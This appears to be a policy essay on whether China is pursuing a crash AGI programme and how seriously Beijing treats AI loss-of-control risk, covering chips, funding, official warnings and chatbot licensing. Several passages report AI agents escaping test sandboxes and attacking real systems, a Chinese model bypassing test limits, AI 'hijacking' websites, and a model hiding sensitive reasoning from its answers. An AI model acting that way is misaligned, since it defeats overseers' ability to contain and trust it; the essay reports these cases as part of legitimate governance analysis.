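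According to leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, cited in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips for 2026. That is nearly sixteen times the size of the ministry's planned data centres, but Liang reckoned that DeepSeek would need four of these chips to match one Nvidia GB300, so the allocation is equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

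Huawei also sold more chips to bigger internet companies than to DeepSeek. If Beijing had chosen DeepSeek to lead a crash programme, the company should have had priority. Liang, however, said his competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips that American rules bar it from buying.

Leia Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity since the 2023 boom, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Some of that equipment may be too old or too scattered to train a frontier model, but a government in a great hurry would presumably have tried to move the usable chips.

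### Unwilling or unable?

American export controls make all of this harder to interpret. China would have few enormous clusters whether it didn't want them or simply couldn't get the chips. Prices don't settle the question the way they did for Alchian. Nvidia's server costs about eight times as much in China as in America, but either an embargo or secret hoarding by the state would raise the price.

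A country may lack a giant AI cluster because export controls limit its supply of chips or because it doesn't want one. Analysts can tell which by looking at choices the controls leave open, such as how the country distributes the chips it has. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million advanced chips and its largest cluster contains 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent. Then its supply doubles. If only a shortage had been holding it back, the largest cluster should grow much more than the total, perhaps to 200,000 chips, or 10 per cent. If the country had never wanted a giant cluster, the largest would grow in proportion to the total, to about 40,000 chips, which is still 2 per cent. The share of chips in the largest cluster is therefore more informative than the number.

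A chip shortage can also lower the share, because a company with too few chips will serve its paying customers before it trains a bigger model. Daily use of AI in China has grown in two years from 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, to more than 140 trillion. But a government running a crash programme could make those customers wait so that training came first.

Funding is also useful evidence of Beijing's intentions, because Washington can keep American investors out of Chinese AI but can't stop Chinese state banks from lending to it. Liang told his investors, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the New York Times that finance would probably limit China more than chips in the long run. If so, the Chinese state is choosing to leave one of the main limits in place, since it could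 pay for a few giant training runs out of funds it already controls. The export controls weaken this evidence, though, because they have also raised the price of chips, which is part of the reason Liang can't afford the largest models.

Beijing's attitude to foreign chips also suggests that it doesn't expect AGI within two years. If it did, it would want every Nvidia chip it could get and would worry about its own chip industry later. Instead, ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least a quarter and gave a larger share to domestic chips, partly to heed Beijing's call, according to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. In December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia to Chinese alternatives.

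Beijing may also fear that Washington will cut off the supply. In November 2026 the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres. Preferring domestic chips is a sensible precaution against a cutoff, and a government that wanted AGI in fifteen years would do the same. The preference is therefore good evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, but poor evidence that it has no long-term ambition to build it.

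Chinese companies and the state seem to have different reasons for not building giant clusters. Alibaba would clearly build more if it could. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that its chief executive said in November that its cloud growth might slow and its plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity might shrink until the company's own chips were ready. ChinaTalk's believer, who blamed the controls, was largely right about companies like Alibaba. The sceptic, who blamed a lack of conviction, better explains the behaviour of the state, which has not put its money, its idle data centres or Huawei's best chips behind one laboratory.

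### Secrecy, travel and publication

Secret recruitment is the hardest sign to observe directly. Outsiders can look for researchers who disappear from conferences, author lists and company websites, as Flyorov did with the American physicists. A change in habits is the best evidence, because continued secrecy from a group that has always been secretive reveals nothing new.

Travel restrictions are easier to notice but have several explanations. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information and that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips, much like the Huawei executive Canada had detained at America's request. A government would want to prevent both whether or not it had a crash programme.

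The leading Chinese companies have mostly released their models openly. DeepSeek has published the weights of all its models since early 2025, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised investors that it would continue to do so. A state that thought these models would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let companies give them away. However, it might allow this while running a separate secret team, so open releases are stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about the whole country.

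CSET searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in Chinese and English, for work related to general AI. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a significant body of research dealt with what CSET called "AGI precursor technologies". The researchers were numerous, with the highest concentration around Beijing, and foreign contributions supported their work but did not drive it. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

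That is a fair conclusion about the scientists, but it is weaker evidence of what the state intends, because researchers choose many of their own subjects. Canadian universities also did plenty of work in those years that could count as a precursor of AGI, and nobody suspects the Canadian government of running a crash programme. One would also expect a broad research policy to produce openly published work by many people, whereas a crash programme would be more likely to make researchers stop publishing.

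The centre's later study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), uses Chinese government notices, institute websites, newspapers and a funding guide to describe two projects in a single city. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". In 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute that is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which AI agents interact. The developers hope AI will learn by interacting with real or simulated surroundings while helping the city manage its factories and population.

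Hannas and colleagues show that state-backed institutes name AGI as their goal and have a theory of how to reach it. They also describe the work as part of "China's national goal" of AGI, which their evidence doesn't establish. For example, they say that the national science foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator, but in the passage they quote from its funding guide, the foundation only asks for realistic simulations in which AI agents can interact, and doesn't mention Wuhan or the management of society.

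The computing power in Wuhan was also modest. An Nvidia H100 chip does about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) of the arithmetic common in AI training. If the Wuhan figures use the same measure, the centre that hosts the academy's main model had the power of about 400 H100s in September 2024. It served 300 companies. On the same basis, all the city's centres together were due to reach the power of about 30,000 H100s in 2025, and the study describes this as the highest concentration in any Chinese city. This looks like a regional industrial policy that includes some very ambitious scientists.

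### What the companies want

The clearest statement of a Chinese AGI aim is Liang's, in the leaked minutes. Bloomberg had not verified the minutes when Fan and Li wrote in July 2026, but people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his remarks. This suggests the minutes are at least roughly accurate.

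In a four-hour meeting with investors, Liang called AGI DeepSeek's "main quest" and said that nearly everything else could wait. He thought the biggest unsolved problem was getting models to keep learning by themselves, and he admitted that his team did not yet know how. He expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, and ChinaTalk thought he didn't sound as if he was racing against time. Nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI, though one wouldn't expect to hear about them at an investor meeting. Liang also said that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company fails. He had a reason to say that, since it reassured investors that he would be careful with money.

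Other founders have said similar things. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's ultimate goal. Baidu's Robin Li has been much more doubtful. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson he thought Chinese companies took AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, more seriously than most people believed, and described himself as an outlier for thinking so. He noted that some laboratories now discuss self-improvement on investor calls.

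Zilan Qian thinks that an organisation's use of the term "AGI" is a poor guide to what it is working on. The term has become a marketing label, and her *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Shanghai bar that calls itself the "AGI Bar". Some laboratories, meanwhile, work on self-improvement without using the term. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives two examples. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training, and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new network designs in two days. The institute presented its research as a contribution to the government's plans for adopting AI.

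In the Shanghai example, state money is already paying for research that Americans would recognise as a step towards AGI. But Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories interpret the "AI+" policy creatively to justify what they already wanted to do. Officials may therefore have funded AGI research when they thought they were paying for useful software.

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through robots. Zhang Peng, who runs the company Z.ai, says developers would first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict how the physical world will respond, then give it hands and feet. The machine would learn in a loop, acting and using the results to update its own model. Liang, however, considers models of the physical world irrelevant to higher intelligence and expects self-improving software to solve robotics later.

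This view has reached the top of the party. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical world. If Chinese leaders agreed and decided to hurry, they might fund sites where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, as some local governments already do, instead of building a giant computing cluster. But China also has an ordinary reason to build these sites, because its workforce is shrinking. An order that all robot makers send their data to one central model would be a clearer sign of haste.

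The signs in the table below are worth watching for in either country, although the sixth applies only if the government faces limits on its chip supply.

| Sign | Effect on the estimate that a crash programme exists | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A fast-rising share of the country's best chips in one or two places | Raises it a lot | One company has outgrown its rivals |
| Rival laboratories lose chips and staff to a single state body | Raises it a lot | A state-brokered merger after a price war |
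| The state keeps the largest clusters growing after private investors pull out | Raises it | A rescue of politically important companies |
| A team that used to publish stops, and its members stop travelling | Raises it | Trade secrets, or fear of arrest abroad |
| All robot makers have to send their data to one central model | Raises it | An attempt to set common industrial standards |
| Chip supply improves and the new chips spread across many owners | Lowers it a lot | A hidden site that got its chips another way |
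| Leading laboratories keep giving away their best models | Lowers it somewhat | A separate secret team |
| A founder or local official says "AGI" | Hardly changes it | Marketing, or a bid for funding |

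## How much weight do China's warnings about losing control deserve?

Chinese officials have warned in writing since September 2024 that people could lose control of AI, and their language has grown more alarming each year. The warnings help in judging whether China is reckless, because a government that doesn't recognise a danger is ignorant of it rather than reckless. But officials might issue them because they really fear this danger, because they want to look responsible abroad, or because they worry about the party losing its own control.

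### From a possibility to a trend

The oldest of these warnings is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two versions. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In September 2025 they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and they made "preventing loss of control" part of one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

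The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (14 September 2026), describes the danger as already present. Its preface says that AI has "already" begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The framework still puts building AI first, calling AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), the expression that Jiang Zemin and Xi Jinping used for development.

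Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the internet regulator's cybersecurity bureau, had named some of the events behind the change. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports her saying that "extreme" loss of control was emerging as a risk. She cited recent safety tests in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and attacked real systems.

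### The leader and the spy chief

Xi's warning is the most authoritative and the least detailed. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

The same day, a Xinhua commentator repeated Xi's list of measures almost word for word but ended it with an older, milder phrase, "safe and controllable". The preface to the 2026 framework used the milder phrase too. By November, a writer in the party's theory journal had reproduced Xi's sentence with its original ending, "always under human control", and Xi had used that phrase again with President Trump. It may therefore be turning into a *tifa*.

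The phrase doesn't specify which humans. An AI system that helped dissidents would be under human control, but the party would certainly try to stop it. If Xi had been thinking only of the party's control over technology, he could have used the existing phrase "safe and controllable", which covers that well. He chose a phrase that contrasts humans with machines, which is slight evidence that he meant keeping machines under human control.

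State Security Minister Chen Yixin is more worried about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. On 13 September he published an essay on governing AI, Caixin reported. He listed six risks, according to a summary by the finance site JRJ, and put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and undermine the political system. The others were cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and war. None of the six is loss of control, and Catherine Thorbecke observed in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen didn't mention human extinction.

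The essay's focus on subversion and spies is a poor guide to what the Politburo thinks, because a spy chief would be expected to write about them. Chen had taken a similar line in an April article, summarised by Trivium China (2026), which discussed AI as a weapon of war. His ministry also pays attention to machines that act by themselves. Four days after his essay, China News Service carried the ministry's account of AI that had "hijacked" websites and secretly built an "underground forum".

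### One sentence in Qiushi

The most alarming warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival.

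The essay is signed Qing Yuan (青原), with no job title or institution. That suggests a pen name, which could belong to one scholar, an official or a team of editors. If a team wrote the essay, it probably gives the journal's line, but if one scholar did, it is a single view that the editors were willing to print. Whoever wrote it, the essay doesn't have the standing of a Central Committee document.

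jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. People who think it signals a policy can point out that Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech at length and presents the essay as a way of carrying it out. The claim about survival wasn't entirely new either, given the expert commentary on the regulator's website. Qiushi's website also reprinted the passage on 27 November, so the editors had evidently not come under pressure to drop it, though a journal that repeats itself is still only one source.

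The post also mentions the opposite reading, that the essay expresses only the journal's own view. The best evidence for this is that the survival warning is Qing Yuan's addition to the passages from Xi. The official Chinese record of Xi's meeting with Trump three days later doesn't include it. Most likely, the leadership hasn't adopted the claim, but a writer in the party's theory journal is now allowed to make it.

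Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the essay's term for an intelligence explosion, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". If they are right, Qing Yuan may not have meant self-improving AI, but the warning about human survival would still stand.

The warning is also a very small part of the essay. It comes near the end of a paragraph about cross-border dangers and supports the conclusion that no country can manage them alone. Qing Yuan then blames "certain countries" for making joint risk assessment harder through export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because wider agreement isn't possible yet. It doesn't call for slower development. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is a strange programme for someone who thinks human survival will soon be in danger.

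Ranked roughly by authority, the warnings look like this:

| Who gave the warning | Standing | What it says about control |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Top leader, in a formal speech | AI must always remain under human control |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Minister, in a signed essay | Six risks, none of them loss of control |
| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | Unidentified writer in the party's theory journal | Models show signs of escaping, and human survival may be at risk |
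| Wang Lihong, September 2026 | Deputy head of a bureau, at a press conference | "Extreme" loss of control is an emerging risk |
| TC260, 2024 to 2026 | Standards committee guided by the internet regulator | A future danger in 2024, self-improvement already visible in 2026 |

The frightening details are all in the lower rows of the table. An American who quotes Qing Yuan as the view of the Chinese government makes the same mistake as one who quotes a provincial AGI plan as national policy.

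### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts overlap little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, between online fraud and Taiwan, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The record contains no reply on AI from Trump and no mention of an agreement about it.

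The American version comes from remarks to the press. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

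Xi may well have agreed to this in private. But Chinese officials take their instructions from the Chinese record, which contains nothing about military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments' accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden included an agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The American and Chinese accounts also use different terms for the technology, which is another reason not to rely on one side's account. After an earlier summit in September, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent used that term in November, but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

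Neither government gave up much to back its words in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

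### How to fear AI and refuse to slow down

In September 2026, in the same week as Chen's essay and the new framework, China dismissed American calls for a slowdown, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The foreign ministry objected to Dario Amodei's proposal, and the Global Times called Anthropic's plan a "Cold War" tactic. Yet on 10 September the same newspaper had given Chinese readers a straightforward account of three Anthropic researchers' warning that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates part of that account.

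Even a government frightened of AI would have had good reasons to turn down Amodei's proposal, so the refusal doesn't show that Chinese leaders don't believe in the danger. Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allowed, which from Beijing looks like an invitation to stay behind. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, does imply that China isn't yet frightened, arguing that someone needs to make it "properly scared".

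China might also achieve very little by slowing down alone. Suppose its leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if nobody slows down, 8 per cent if only China does, and 3 per cent if both countries do. Because the Americans are ahead, slowing down alone would cut the risk by only two percentage points, and China would fall further behind. A joint slowdown would cut it by seven points and could leave the gap about the same. A government with these beliefs would sincerely warn about the danger and still refuse to slow down first.

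Chinese officials may also think they can make AI safer without slowing its development. Qing Yuan wants monitoring, testing and emergency response built into AI so that governance stops lagging behind the technology. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a clause on using AI to manage risks. A commentary on Guangming Online describes this as governing AI with AI. The plan would be reasonable if the tools worked, but if they didn't, officials would be relying on a precaution that had never held back a dangerous model.

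Chinese people also worry about who will lead in AI. In the post that Zhang translated, Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills, wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He wants the best systems to be open and cheap. Someone in his position may be more immediately worried about an American company having perfect control of its AI than about one losing control of it.

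The way to tell whether China's government fears losing control of AI is to offer China and the United States the same limits and a way of checking them. An indifferent government would have little reason to accept. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's refusal to slow down unilaterally is therefore weak evidence about what it would do under a mutual agreement.

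### Guidance without penalties

China's domestic rules don't depend on American cooperation, so they are a better test of how seriously Beijing takes loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are the closest thing to a rule on the subject. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

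The document's legal form is weaker than its language. *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents, lists it as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents". Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, and an "opinion" is none of these. The regulator could still punish a company whose agent broke a law. It also decides whether many AI services may open to the public, so a company would be unwise to ignore its advice.

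| Measure | Is it mandatory? | Who enforces it? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | No, it is guidance | Nobody | Nothing |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | They are official instructions but not a formal rule | The internet regulator and the bodies that issued them with it | No penalty of their own, though other laws may apply |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force since January 2026 | Yes, but its duties fall on the state | Government departments | Nothing for developers under this article |
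| Outside safety tests | No, developers may commission them | Regulators are to make spot checks | No fixed penalty |
| A general AI law | It doesn't exist yet | Undecided | Undecided |

Chinese officials have been slow to produce a general AI law. Chinese scholars published two proposed drafts in spring 2024. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, but that research is still some way from producing a bill.

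Testing is at an early stage too. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a state research institute describes a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the internet regulator, admits in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. None of these tests would directly show whether a model was likely to escape its operators' control.

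China can write binding AI rules when it wants to. The index lists formal measures on recommendation algorithms, chatbots, facial recognition and labels for AI-generated content. In April 2026, a month before the agent guidelines, the authorities issued formal measures on AI services that imitate human companions. No formal measure specifically covers models that escape their operators. This gap isn't proof of indifference, because lawmakers can define a missing label much more easily than a dangerous degree of autonomy, and Chinese regulators often try out an idea in guidance first. But the framework has included loss of control since 2024, and the guidance still carries no penalty.

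### Fear, regime security or diplomacy?

The case for sincere concern is strongest for the regulators and their technical advisers. Two years before the American alarm of September 2026, they described an AI that copies itself and seeks power, in a document meant largely for Chinese developers. That scenario does little to help censor dissidents. The party's press has also given the subject some coverage. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

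The regulators' concern would be more convincing if it clearly extended to Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the limits of a test environment. At her press conference a few weeks later, Wang Lihong accused certain countries of inventing test reports to smear other countries' models. She didn't name a report, so she may not have meant this one.

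Chinese companies are also pursuing the self-improvement that the 2026 framework describes as a reason for vigilance. Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The best evidence that Beijing's warnings are sincere would be an order that made such a company report this work, submit it to outside testers or stop when a test failed, especially if the order delayed a model that Beijing badly wanted.

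Regime security explains Chen's priorities and why so many of the binding rules deal with what citizens see and hear. It explains the passages about self-replication much less well. Concern for regime security is also compatible with fear of losing control of AI, since a party that tolerates no rival organisation has good reason to fear a machine that obeys nobody. Regime security would look like the main motive if officials punished a laboratory for a chatbot's political answers but ignored an agent that broke out of its test environment.

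Diplomacy probably explains some of the timing. Xi spoke about human control at an international conference the month China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, and again when he met Trump. Both occasions let him present China as the responsible power. The date of the Qiushi essay is weaker evidence, because the journal comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month. But the most alarming sentence appeared in a Chinese journal that party officials read, and Xi's remarks to foreigners were much tamer. If diplomacy were the whole explanation, one would expect the reverse. The diplomatic explanation would be stronger if Chinese-language warnings faded once Washington relaxed its export controls.

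On this evidence, the regulators' fear is probably real. It is unclear how far senior leaders share it, and they have put growth and political security first. The warnings deserve some weight as evidence that parts of the state recognise the danger, but very little as evidence that China will hold back. They also mean that the government won't be able to claim ignorance if a Chinese model escapes after a company has skipped basic precautions.

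Such an escape would also help distinguish between the three motives. A government that was mainly afraid of the technology would stop the work, find out what had happened and probably tell the Americans through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September. One that cared mainly about its own security might act just as fast but hide the incident, especially from its citizens. If the warnings were mostly diplomacy, officials would be more likely to deny the escape or blame foreigners, and let the company carry on.

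## Does a regime that wants control avoid AI it cannot control?

Some people who fear AI find the Chinese Communist Party's love of power reassuring. A party that tolerates no rivals, they reason, won't build one. The argument goes like this:

1. The party puts its own survival in power above everything else.
2. An AI that nobody could control would threaten that survival.
3. The party can stop any company in China from building one.
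4. Therefore China won't build one.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, said in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that China's government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist, because the "last thing they want is to lose that control". Tegmark credits Elon Musk with putting the idea to Chinese officials. According to the South China Morning Post, Musk said in 2023 that he had warned senior leaders in China that a superintelligence could usurp the party's power, and that he thought the warning had "resonated".

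Tegmark also says that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month after Musk's warning, but the dates don't fit. Musk visited at the end of May 2023. The internet regulator had already published its draft rules for chatbots in April, and it finalized them in July, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The rules also became looser between April and July, which would be surprising if the government had just learned that AI might overthrow it.

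Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, gives a better-informed version in an interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih thinks the party will accept slower growth, and even deaths, rather than lose some of its power over banks or scientists. On AI, he cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech, which said, in Shih's paraphrase, that China must develop the brakes along with the technology. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has such people. He infers this from how the party treats other companies, but the inference seems reasonable.

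The first premise is probably true, but it gives the party a reason to avoid only dangers to itself. A Chinese model that escaped and wrecked hospital networks abroad could kill many people without threatening the party.

### Fear of words and fear of machines

When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. He also said the party fears that someone hostile, at home or abroad, will use AI to undermine it. In both cases, the threat is a person using AI as a tool. An AI that pursued its own goals would be a different danger, and switching it off might not work. Switching off a chatbot stops it from publishing, but doesn't stop a copy that is already running on someone else's servers.

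Most of the binding rules are about speech. In November 2025 Beijing formalised rules under which companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data, and chatbots must pass an ideological test before release, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content over about three months that year.

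China's AI rules burden companies. When Zhipu filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it in compliance with the rules, which include a duty to stop illegal information from spreading. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection than California's AI law, which requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control.

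Censorship could still help with safety. Singer and Sheehan (2025) note in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese regulators learned from their early rules on algorithms what information to ask companies for and which interventions were technically feasible. A regulator that already tests chatbots and can block their release could add a test for dangerous behaviour much faster than one starting from nothing.

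The existing tests check a model's answers, which may reveal little about how it would behave. An audit of DeepSeek's model found that politically sensitive content often appeared in its internal reasoning and then disappeared from its answer. A censor can accept this because most users only care about the answer, but someone worried about losing control of a model wants to know whether its answers conceal something.

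Censors can also tolerate occasional failures, but a single failure to control an AI could be disastrous. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have relaxed a little about chatbots because a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a viral post reaches millions.

Chinese regulators have slowed at least one kind of AI for reasons unrelated to speech. In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using a Xiaomi car's assisted-driving mode. Carmakers had expected the government to approve certain autonomous driving systems that year and were preparing to mass-produce cars with them, but regulators slowed the approvals. So Beijing will hold back a prized industry over physical danger, at least after a public tragedy. If an AI escaped from a laboratory, the warning might be less obvious.

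### Do the leaders think AI is uncontrollable?

In January 2026 Xi told officials that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should act early to prevent problems. This and other official warnings about losing control are some evidence that the leaders think the danger is real. There is much less evidence that they think it is near, as ChinaTalk found in early 2025.

Chinese officials increasingly see unemployment caused by AI as a threat. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The party also worries about how worried people are. The government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. The party seems to be acting to stay in power, and this probably slows the use of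 AI in offices and factories, but a laboratory could keep developing more capable models.

A leader who expects AGI soon must also decide whether anyone could control it. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), Tegmark says whoever gets AGI first will lose control to it. A leader who believed this would have nothing to gain from building AGI. One who thought AGI was dangerous but controllable would still see something to gain, and would worry that the Americans might get it first.

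If Xi feared an American superintelligence as much as Scott Bessent fears a Chinese one, the party's survival would become a reason to build AGI as well as a reason to avoid it. Suppose he thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a Chinese AGI would topple the party, and a 20 per cent chance that the Americans would topple it if they alone had AGI. He would then build AGI to improve the party's chances of survival.

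The regime-survival argument is therefore strongest if the leaders think nobody can control AGI. But Ding's "brakes" and the official phrase "safe and controllable" suggest they think people can keep control with the right precautions. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes a party that wants safety measures but worries that they will slow progress.

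### How a chatbot gets permission

China's power to stop AI companies is easiest to see in its approval process for public chatbots, which MERICS, a German research institute, calls a "de-facto licensing regime". In outline, it works like this:

1. A company checks whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. If so, it has to go through the process.
2. It filters its training data and tests how the model answers politically sensitive questions.
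3. It applies through the internet regulator's local office.
4. If the company is offering its own model, the national regulator has to put the service on a register. If its product only calls a model that is already on the register, the local office can register it.
5. Once the service is online, the company must display the model's name and its registration number.

Baidu waited about five months for the regulator to clear ERNIE, which was approved in August 2023 along with ten other models. But the final rules had come out only a month earlier, so ERNIE's delay is a poor guide to how long a review takes. ChinaTalk does say that some companies wait several months.

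Approvals have since become routine. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Singer and Sheehan, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest total from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | Services added to the national register | Total at the end of the period |
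|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

Local offices had registered another 955 products by the end of October 2026. The numbers could be rising because the regulator has become more lenient, more companies are applying, or companies have learned how to pass. The regulator's notice gives only the number of services that passed, which isn't enough to tell which of these explains the increase.

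The process covers public release but not internal development. The April 2023 draft would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The final rules require a model's output to comply only if the public can see it. A laboratory can therefore train a model, keep it private and use it to help build the next one without going through this process. Developers could lose control of a self-improving AI at that stage, before anyone applied to release it.

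Officials may close this gap. In November 2026 they announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but the reports included no timetable.

Open-weight models are another gap in control, because the company that releases them cannot shut down the copies other people run. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the controls would cover the most capable models.

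*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing apparently wants a say in which technology leaves the country. But a government that mainly feared AI it couldn't switch off would be unlikely to let companies publish the weights, unless it thought current models were harmless.

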